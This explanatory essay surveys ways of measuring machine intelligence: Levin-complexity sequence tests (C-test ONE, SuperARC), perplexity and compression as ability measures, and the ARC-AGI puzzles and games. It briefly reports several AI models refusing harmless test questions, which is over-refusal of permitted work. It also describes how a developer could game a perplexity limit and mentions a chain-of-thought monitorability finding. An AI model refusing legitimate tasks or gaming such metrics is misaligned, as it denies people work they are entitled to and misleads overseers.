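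Human results are also a poor guide to how hard a question is for a machine, and machines have no natural norm group of their own. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that a programmer could write a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the difficult ones. A group of existing AI systems is only a partial substitute for a norm group, because it can't be used to measure the difficulty of questions that none of them can solve yet. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore recommend calculating difficulty from the question itself.

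### Levin complexity and the cost of a search

Someone who has no clues about the program behind a sequence can't find it by running programs one after another, because some programs never stop. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin solved this problem by running all the programs in parallel and giving each program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets one step in every 1,024, so if the right program is 10 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about a million steps of searching.

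In general, the search takes up to 2^ℓ · τ steps, where τ is the program's running time. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ, and Levin complexity is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce the sequence x:

Kt(x) = min {ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)}

In the example, Kt is about 10 + 10 = 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the search time. A 5-bit program that needed a million steps would total 25 bits and take about 32 million steps to find, so the shortest program isn't always the easiest to discover.

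Kt is computable because a searcher who has found a program with a total of 20 bits can abandon any other program once its total passes 20. But Kt gives only an upper limit on difficulty, because a solver with relevant knowledge doesn't have to search blindly.

### The C-test of 1998

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea in the C-test, a set of letter sequences for the test taker to continue. They generated the sequences with programs for a very simple computer. The complexity of a sequence, k, was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that produced it. This scale required no human scores, but they used their own judgment to choose the range of k from 7 to 14, since sequences below 7 seemed trivial to them and those above 14 were challenging.

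Difficulty means little if a question has several good answers. One puzzle that Sanghi and Dowe quote, "wi..nt", asks for letters that finish one word and start another. SE works (wise, sent), but so do DE (wide, dent) and RE (wire, rent). The C-test excluded such cases with a rule that no program of similar length may fit the letters shown and then continue differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, illustrates the rule with two sequences:

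- *a, b, c, a* is acceptable at low difficulty, because every short program that fits continues with b.
- *a, b, b, c, c* is not acceptable. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c. If a single a comes first and every later letter appears twice, the next letter is d. Both rules are about equally simple.

The C-test uses mathematics instead of a human norm group to set difficulty. In a small trial, people's C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ test results. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that Sanghi and Dowe's narrow program could score slightly better than people on the C-test too, and that it solved some problems of high complexity.

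### A language model as the reference machine

The C-test's simple computer has no built-in knowledge of the world, so it needs a program that spells out all seven names to produce the days of the week, a sequence almost anyone would find easy. Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, therefore uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are descriptions in ordinary language or code, and the model runs one by reading it and writing out the sequence.

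The length of a description in words would be a poor measure, since some words are much more predictable than others. C-test ONE instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which is a word or part of a word. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The cost of a description p, for a model that has already read the start of the sequence, x, is

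c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the description's i-th token. The difficulty of continuing x with the terms y is then

Kt(y | x) = min {c(p | x) + log₂ τ(p, x)}

The minimum is taken over all descriptions that lead the model to continue x with y, and τ is the number of tokens the model generates in doing so. If the model continues the sequence correctly without any description, only the second term remains.

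Hernández-Orallo's example is "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The intended rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so the next countries are Albania, Greece and Turkey. A list of the countries also describes the sequence, but it gets longer with each country, while the rule stays the same length. Another rule might add "except Albania" and continue with Greece. Exceptions like this can give any sequence more than one continuation, so C-test ONE excludes a competing rule if it is longer than the intended rule by at least the length of the shortest exception clause.

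"Adriatic countries clockwise from Italy" is a more serious rival. It fits all five countries and also gives Albania next, but after Albania it has to stop or return to Italy. It is about as simple to state as the intended rule, so five countries are probably too few for a fair question. Showing Albania and Greece as well would rule it out.

### How the software makes a question

The example about countries isn't part of the test, and Hernández-Orallo gives no measured difficulty for it. The test's questions come from an automated procedure in which Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes and checks the rules. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on one inexpensive graphics card.

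1. *Generation.* Gemini gets a theme, a number of facts to draw on and a number of operations to apply. It writes a rule and the sequence that follows from it.
2. *Validation.* Gemini runs the rule again several times without seeing the original answer. The sequence is valid if the results agree.
3. *Check for rivals.* Gemini rewords the rule to make it cheaper, and writes up to six rivals at each of several lengths of the sequence. The software adds three mechanical rivals, such as repeating the terms shown. It shows more terms until every rival costs at least 20.6 bits more than the cheapest wording of the rule.
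4. *Certification.* Qwen3-14B reads the terms shown, together with a hint or a full rule, and has to produce up to 20 more terms. The cheapest description that works sets the difficulty.

The check for rivals measures the length of a description for a model that hasn't seen the sequence. If the model had seen it, the rival "repeat the terms shown" would have almost no length, because the model could copy the terms, and no question would ever pass. Certification, however, takes the visible terms into account, since the test taker can see them too.

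One of the questions, which begins "1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday", cycles through Michelin stars, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The shortest wording of its rule is 131.5 bits long, so any alternative rule must be longer than 152.1 bits for the question to pass the check. If the question shows only five terms, it fails, because a rule that repeats those five is 138.9 bits long. It passes with 13 terms, since the shortest alternative is then 165 bits long.

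Those 13 terms include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, but not umami, which comes next. Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" both without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes", but it answered correctly with "5 basic tastes". That hint contributes 31.6 bits to the difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model generated contribute another 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits.

Twelve language models then had three attempts each at the next five terms. They were right in 14 of the 36 attempts, and the most common mistake was again to start over with "sweet". This mistake shows a weakness in the check for rivals. A rule with four tastes fits all 13 terms, and Gemini proposed one, but its wording took at least 165 bits. Adding "four" to the shortest wording of the intended rule would probably add far less than 20.6 bits. The software searches for the shortest wording of the intended rule but uses each rival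 as Gemini first wrote it, so it can miss a good alternative.

Hernández-Orallo later found three questions with a simpler reading than the intended one. One shows the numbered words "Mary had a little lamb". The official answer starts the line again with "Mary", so a model that continues the nursery rhyme gets no credit.

### What the twelve models could solve

Gemini produced 151 sequences, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of them passed the check for rivals and 51 were certified. An answer counted as correct only if all five terms were right. The table shows the average share of correct attempts on the certified questions:

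| Difficulty in bits | Questions | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder question always had a lower success rate. Given the number of questions, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.87 and −0.67. Without the three questions that have a simpler reading, the correlation is −0.84. Because the difficulty measure doesn't use anyone's test results, this correlation is good evidence that the measure predicts difficulty.

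A much cruder measure, the number of characters in Gemini's original rule, also predicts success fairly well, with a correlation of −0.68. The difference between the measures is larger when Phi-4-reasoning, a model of similar size, is the reference machine. The correlation is then −0.72 for Levin complexity and −0.36 for the number of characters. Running time contributes very little, because even 12,000 tokens add less than 14 bits. With Qwen3-14B, the correlation without it is −0.78. The results therefore support measuring difficulty by description length, but they hardly test the running-time term, which distinguishes Levin complexity from Kolmogorov complexity.

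A model's ability on C-test ONE is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results predicts it would get half the questions right. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 143 bits. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The two rankings correlate at 0.76, so C-test ONE measures something that also matters in other tests. But ten models are a small sample, and all of them had broad training. A program written only for sequences, like the one from 2003, might do well on C-test ONE without having the wider abilities of these models.

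Some wrong answers may also reflect the conditions of the test. Several Anthropic models refused to answer certain questions, possibly because safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around the models' rules. Hernández-Orallo let other models answer in their place and counted any remaining refusals as failures. Leaving out these models' non-answers doesn't change the correlation of −0.79. GPT-5 nano reached its token limit before answering in 73 of its 213 attempts on the 71 questions without rivals, so its score partly reflects that limit.

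### How a weak model can test a stronger one

The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, falls to one third at 190 bits and stays below that up to 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest question. Qwen3-14B, a far weaker model, certified every question in that range. Gemini starts with the rule, so Qwen3-14B only has to follow it, which is much easier than discovering it.

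A question about snooker balls shows how large the gap can be. Its first terms are "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours follow their order of value in the game, but each number takes six steps. Brown is the fourth ball and is worth 4 points:

- Multiply 4 by 4 to get 16, and square it to get 256.
- Add the digits of 256 to get 13, and add the ball's position, 4, to get 17.
- Reverse the digits to get 71. An even result would then be halved, but 71 is odd and stays as it is.

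Qwen3-14B applied this rule correctly when it had the full text, and the question received a difficulty of 303 bits. The twelve models saw 60 terms without the rule. Nearly all continued the colours correctly, but none got the numbers right in any of the 36 attempts.

The examiner can't be too weak, however. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-14B, certified only 32 questions, none above 190 bits, because it made mistakes following the more complicated rules. The scale would also rate the difficulty of some rules far too low. A code for scrambling text, for example, can be extremely hard to work out from its output but still get a low difficulty in bits, because its description is short and it runs quickly. The present questions avoid this problem mainly because a small language model can't carry out such codes on its own.

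Only ten questions fall between 190 and 380 bits, and just one of them is above 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten in most of its attempts, but with so few questions, its true success rate in this range could be as low as 3% or as high as 56%. More questions would reduce this uncertainty, and they are cheap to make. Hernández-Orallo estimates that the Gemini calls for 100 valid sequences cost about $140.

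A question with a high number of bits also isn't necessarily a good test of intelligence. The snooker question is hard because its rule chains together arbitrary steps, and finding such chains may have little to do with the problems people want machines to solve. Hernández-Orallo accepts that C-test ONE covers only sequences. He suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the solution, as in his 2015 proposal.

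### How far the bits depend on the reference machine

The software can't try every possible description, so each difficulty is an upper bound, and the error ranges from tiny to large. For a question about month names spelled backwards, the hint that worked took 39.5 bits, while "Months reversed", which the software never tried, takes 38. One question about the three little pigs has a difficulty of 237 bits because Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out the building materials and all the days of the week. Yet the six strongest models solved it in 78% of their attempts. A blind search of 2²³⁷ steps is impossible, so these models must have found the pattern in far fewer steps.

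A question's difficulty can also vary widely with the reference machine. The question about months has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule. The three machines still rank the twelve test takers almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. This is better evidence of stability than the 2011 AIQ experiments offered. But Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the questions for all three machines, and two of the machines belong to the same model family. Only Qwen3-14B certified any question above 190 bits, so results on the hardest questions can't be compared across machines.

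The language model also makes difficulty depend partly on human culture, even though C-test ONE needs no human judge, norm group or baseline. The model learns its probabilities from human writing, so it counts a description as short if it resembles what people often write. The questions are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, with themes such as snooker, Michelin stars and the ranks of the British peerage. Somebody who had never heard of the peerage could fail an easy question about it even if they reasoned well. Hernández-Orallo calls the choice of English and Western themes a convenience and says that testers could use models for other languages and cultures. Those models would bring their own cultural biases.

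### SuperARC and sequences without culture

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make a "human-agnostic" test. Many of its sequences consist only of 0s and 1s, so knowing about tastes or snooker doesn't help. To estimate a sequence's complexity, the researchers run a very large number of small programs and record their outputs. They count a sequence as simple if many of these programs produce it.

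In one experiment, three models for predicting numerical data had to supply the last digit of binary sequences. Some sequences were random, and others, which the researchers call climbers, had a hidden recursive pattern. On the random ones, all three did about as well as guessing, as they should. On the climbers, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%. The researchers used their own complexity estimate both to identify the climbers and as the gold standard, so the comparison depends heavily on that method being right.

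In other experiments, language models had to write a formula or program that reproduced a sequence of numbers. As the sequences became more complex, the models' answers grew longer and often just repeated the sequence. Such an answer is correct but explains nothing, like the list of countries in the Mediterranean example. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and doesn't check whether other continuations fit equally well. The second objection matters most for prediction, where a model may lose a mark for an answer that fits an equally simple rule.

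King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models are "still far" from general intelligence. SuperARC only weakly supports that conclusion. The models in its formula and program experiments include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so we can infer little from the results about the systems of late 2026. Using 0s and 1s removes most cultural knowledge from the questions, but also most of what people and language models normally reason about.

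## Prediction of unseen text as a measure of intelligence

C-test ONE uses a language model's probabilities to measure how hard a question is. The same probabilities can measure the model. The tester gives the model a text it has never seen, one token at a time, and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. Nobody has to judge the answers or write an answer key, because the correct answer is the next token of the text.

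### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

Suppose a message can contain only the letters A, B and C, and somebody wants to store "ABA" in as few bits as possible. The sender and the receiver have copies of the same predictor. A method called arithmetic coding gives every possible message its own section of the line from 0 to 1:

1. Before the first letter, the predictor gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. A therefore gets the first half of the line, from 0 to 0.5.
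2. After A, the predictor gives A and B 1/4 each, and C 1/2. The sender divides the section in those proportions, and B gets the part from 0.125 to 0.25.
3. After AB, the predictor gives A a probability of 1/2. A gets the first half of the remaining section, from 0.125 to 0.1875.

In binary, the numbers in this last section are the ones that begin with 0.0010, so the sender stores the four bits 0010. The receiver sees that this number lies in A's half of the line, runs the predictor to find out how to divide that half, reads off B, and continues until the message has three letters.

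The final section is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16 of the line, so picking it out takes 4 bits. C-test ONE's formula for the length of a description gives the same total, 1 + 2 + 1 bits. A better predictor that gave B a probability of 1/2 in step 2 would have saved one bit. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) uses the method with a real language model, feeding the model's probabilities for each next byte into the arithmetic coder.

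A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If it needs two more bits to store a text ending in "dog" than the same text ending in "cat", its code implies that "cat" is four times as probable.

### Mahoney's test and the Hutter Prize

Matthew Mahoney proposed compression as an alternative to the Turing test in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). His argument starts with a machine that can compute the probability of any human dialogue. When a judge asks a question, the machine can find the probability of a particular answer by dividing the probability of the dialogue including that answer by the probability of the dialogue up to that point. If these are 4 × 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻²⁰, it should give that answer 40% of the time. A machine that chose all its replies this way would answer as people do, so a judge could only guess whether it was human.

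The argument is sound for near-perfect prediction, but it doesn't establish what lower level of accuracy would be enough to pass. A model could predict almost every word of a dialogue well and still fail on the few words that a careful judge would use to identify it as a machine. Mahoney's test removes the human judge from the imitation test, but the model must still imitate the people who wrote the dialogue.

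In 2006 Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia. Since 2020 the task has been to compress a file of one billion bytes. An entry's size includes both the compressed file and the program that unpacks it, because a contestant could otherwise hide the whole text inside the program. This total is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the original file. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of about 110.8 million bytes in 2024, or 0.89 bits per character.

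Large language models predict text far better than the programs that win the prize, but they are too large to compete for it. A model with 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 28 billion bytes, 28 times the size of the file. Developers therefore don't count the model's size, and instead guard against memorisation by testing the model on text that wasn't in its training data.

Scores of this kind correlate with other measures of ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The fewer bits per character a model needed to encode text from the relevant field, the higher its average score, with a correlation of about −0.95. This is strong evidence that the measure works for models that differ mainly in how well they learned to predict text. It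 is little evidence that it works for models whose abilities come from later kinds of training, which have become much more important since.

### OpenAI's published scores

Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

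In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the first stage, which he describes as training a compressor. His post gives the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. All the models predicted the same code, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of their training data.

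Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the correct one, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the text:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th token. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached values below 0.8.

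These values use the natural logarithm, so dividing them by ln 2 (0.693) converts them to bits, which gives 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 and 1.31 for GPT-4. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines plain perplexity as e raised to the power of L, which is 2.69 for GPT-3.5 and 2.48 for GPT-4. On average, GPT-4 was therefore as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. Misreading the published values as bits would give GPT-3.5 a perplexity of only 1.99.

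Pachocki says that one model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of 2.14, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Nobody has a formula for deriving specific abilities from log-perplexity, so Pachocki's forecast rests on the general pattern that more capable models have had lower scores.

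Even an ideal predictor would score above zero, because some of the text, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name, is unpredictable in principle. Nobody knows what the ideal score is, so a score of 0.76 doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would accept limits based partly on perplexity and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

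### A sudden improvement in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the scores, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next level in about five or six months.

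The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. A straight line also fits the earlier period poorly. The score fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only about 0.01 over the next two years for most of OpenAI's models. An analyst who measured the slow period from GPT-4 onwards would find a much larger acceleration.

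The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out code. All the models predicted the same code, so the effect of an unusually hard or easy selection would partly cancel out when comparing them, unless the code happened to resemble the newest models' training data.

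Anthropic's scores are a partial check on OpenAI's, because the two companies used different code. METR thinks Anthropic's log-perplexity also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's scores had kept improving while OpenAI's were nearly flat. Anthropic's scores make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, but they support a smaller acceleration than OpenAI's curve suggests.

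### Ability at the same log-perplexity

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it ignores everything a model learns later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists the base models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's code next to an index of general ability that Anthropic uses:

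| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They score far higher on the index than GPT-4o, although their base models and GPT-4o predict code equally well. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

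The gap doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 129, o3 scores 147, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores 154. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in log-perplexity. Anyone who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much perplexity fails to measure about the performance of models whose weights anyone can download. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of their base models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounts for 90% of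 the variation in scores.

By this estimate, a model scores 6.9 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models. He isn't sure that it does. The estimate changes more when he uses models from only one developer, although 52% stays within the margins of error.

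Epoch's index and log-perplexity also began to improve faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of ability began to rise faster around when developers started relying on reinforcement learning and written reasoning. OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat then and began to fall steeply in 2026. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change at that point.

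Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December 2026. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively they use a long answer, and that the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. Scores on a benchmark that allows long answers depend on both skills, while log-perplexity measures only the first. The hypothesis comes from a research note, which METR reviews less strictly than its reports, but it fits the figures for GPT-4o and o3 well.

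Pachocki acknowledges in his post that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. He argues that we should still track the base model, because the later techniques draw on what it has learned. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) offers some support, finding that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. But if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter define it, we should measure the finished system. By that definition, o3 is more intelligent than GPT-4o, and log-perplexity is a good measure of one component of intelligence.

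The number is also an average, so it can hide large changes on the tokens that matter. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation. An older model gives the correct result a probability of 1%, a newer one gives it 90%, and they are equally good at everything else. Only the newer model can do the calculation, yet the averages differ by just ln(0.9/0.01)/1,000, or 0.0045. A small improvement on the other 999 tokens, which include brackets, indentation and common words, could change the average by as much.

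### The choice of text

Testers have to choose the text, just as they have to choose a reference machine to measure universal intelligence. OpenAI chose code, but Ord objects that developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so the newest models may look better on this text than on novels or news.

Ivanov's results are the best available evidence on whether the choice of text matters. He measured perplexity on three collections: code, web text and miscellaneous material. The scores correlated strongly across collections, and his estimate hardly changed with the collection he used. Agreement was sometimes weaker between individual datasets within the collections, which is a reason to distrust a single small dataset. All 19 of his models were also general-purpose. A model trained almost entirely on code would presumably rank very differently on code than on other text.

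People wrote most of the text in any such collection, so their habits and interests determine what the test rewards. The test can still measure ability above human level. Predicting the measurements in a physics paper, for example, requires knowledge of the physics, even though the paper's author only had to copy them into a table. But a highly capable system can do badly because it has little knowledge of how people write, like the bat that French's philosophers refused to certify as flying.

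### Tokenisers and leaked text

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Suppose model A's tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and model B's cuts it into 800 longer ones. If A has a log-perplexity of 0.90 and B has 1.10, B is the better predictor, because its total for the file is 880 and A's is 900. B's log-perplexity looks worse only because it is an average per token, and each of B's tokens contains more text.

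*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total by the same number of tokens. In the example, B's corrected score is 880/1,000, or 0.88. Dividing by the number of characters works equally well. Ivanov used corrected scores of this kind, and Huang and colleagues measured bits per character.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its published scores for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the new tokeniser produces fewer tokens, the scores from GPT-4o onwards are too high compared with GPT-4's. Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then be an error. The steep fall in 2026 would be harder to explain this way, unless the tokeniser changed again.

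Test text that leaks into training data is a problem because a model can memorise it. Ivanov avoided this by using only text that appeared after the training data of all 19 models ended. OpenAI's code is private, so training data collected from the internet is unlikely to include it. But files from the same codebase often share functions and naming conventions. If later models trained on other parts of the codebase, their scores could improve without the models improving as much on unfamiliar code.

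Using private code to prevent leaks makes it harder to compare companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values, according to both METR and Anthropic. A common measure would require a shared text that no developer had trained on, and developers would have to replace it once it leaked. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and it wants to combine several measures instead of relying on loss alone.

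A developer could also manipulate the score. Contestants in the Hutter Prize want a low number, which is hard to get without predicting well. Under a limit like the one Pachocki proposes, companies would want to keep their numbers high, which is much easier. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is. Kaplan warns of less obvious methods, such as changing the mixture of training data or the format of the test. He adds that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

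### Prediction without action

A text predictor never has to act, so it doesn't have to decide what to find out, give up a small reward now for a larger one later, or deal with the results of its own mistakes.

Supporters can reply that much of what people write describes actions. Working out what a chess player is planning, for example, helps to predict the next move in the record of a game. AIXI also shows that prediction can be the larger part of an ideal agent, since AIXI adds only a search through every possible future to its predictions.

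A real machine cannot search every possible future, so it has to choose which ones to consider and when to stop. Two systems with equally good predictors can differ greatly in how well they make these choices. A tester who wants to know whether a system can explore and plan therefore has to give it a task in which it must act, such as a game it has never played.

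## Learning and planning in unfamiliar games

Researchers have long tested programs on collections of games, so that a program written for a single game can't do well. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs received the rules of an unfamiliar board game in a logical notation shortly before they played it. The Arcade Learning Environment of 2013 collected dozens of Atari video games, and the General Video Game AI competition of 2014 used games that the entrants hadn't seen. But a game stops being unfamiliar once a program has practised it enough. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score by practising each one for the equivalent of about 38 days.

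### Skill bought with data

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a skill that took a huge amount of practice is weak evidence of intelligence. For example, when OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game, while the champions had learned from a tiny fraction of that. With enough data, even a program that only looks up the most similar stored case, much like Block's conversation machine, can reach any level of skill.

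Chollet's formal measure starts from the shortest program that solves a task well enough, and expresses three quantities as fractions of that program's length:

- *Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the learner has before it starts.
- *Experience* is the share that it receives during practice. Information it fails to absorb counts again when it comes back.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that nobody could get from the shortest program that handles the practice situations.

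The learner's efficiency on a task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose the difficulty is 0.6. A learner that starts with 0.1 of the solution and receives 0.5 during practice scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. A learner that starts with 0.5 and receives 1.0, because it needs the same lessons repeatedly, scores 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. The full measure averages these scores over many tasks and courses of practice, weighted by how much the tester values each task and level of skill.

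Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because the shortest programs are incomputable and there is no way to measure how much of a solution a trained neural network already contains. The ARC puzzles follow the idea only loosely. Their designers limit experience by showing very few examples, and try to limit prior knowledge to basic notions that everybody has. The score is the share of puzzles solved, without adjusting for either.

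### One puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

A public training puzzle shows five pairs of grids like this one, where # is a coloured cell and a dot is a black one. The gaps in the output are only for readability.

```
Input      Output

# . #      # . #  . . .  # . #
. . .      . . .  . . .  . . .
. # .      . # .  . . .  . # .

           . . .  . . .  . . .
           . . .  . . .  . . .
           . . .  . . .  . . .

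           . . .  # . #  . . .
           . . .  . . .  . . .
           . . .  . # .  . . .
```

The solver then gets a new input:

```
# . #
# . #
# # .
```

In the output, each coloured cell of the small grid is replaced by a copy of the whole small grid, and everything else stays black. The answer is therefore a nine-by-nine grid with six copies of the new pattern.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles and 64% on its public evaluation puzzles.

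The best program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the 2025 winner solved 24% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%.

Developers can also raise a model's skill at these puzzles through large amounts of practice. A model can invent new puzzles and solve them, a program can check the answers, and the developer can then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with both sets, deliberately or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those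 numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This shows only that the model had learned the format, not that it had practised on millions of puzzles, but it makes it hard to assume that this kind of problem is new to a model.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy the pattern in the top left corner.

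Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic moves, and later ones combine what the player has learned. After the first level, random play should pass a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They also compared program lengths to check that the games were different. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

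ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private. It made them harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. It tests the leading companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves the other 55 for its annual contest.

The score compares the machine's number of actions with a human baseline. For each level the machine completes, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

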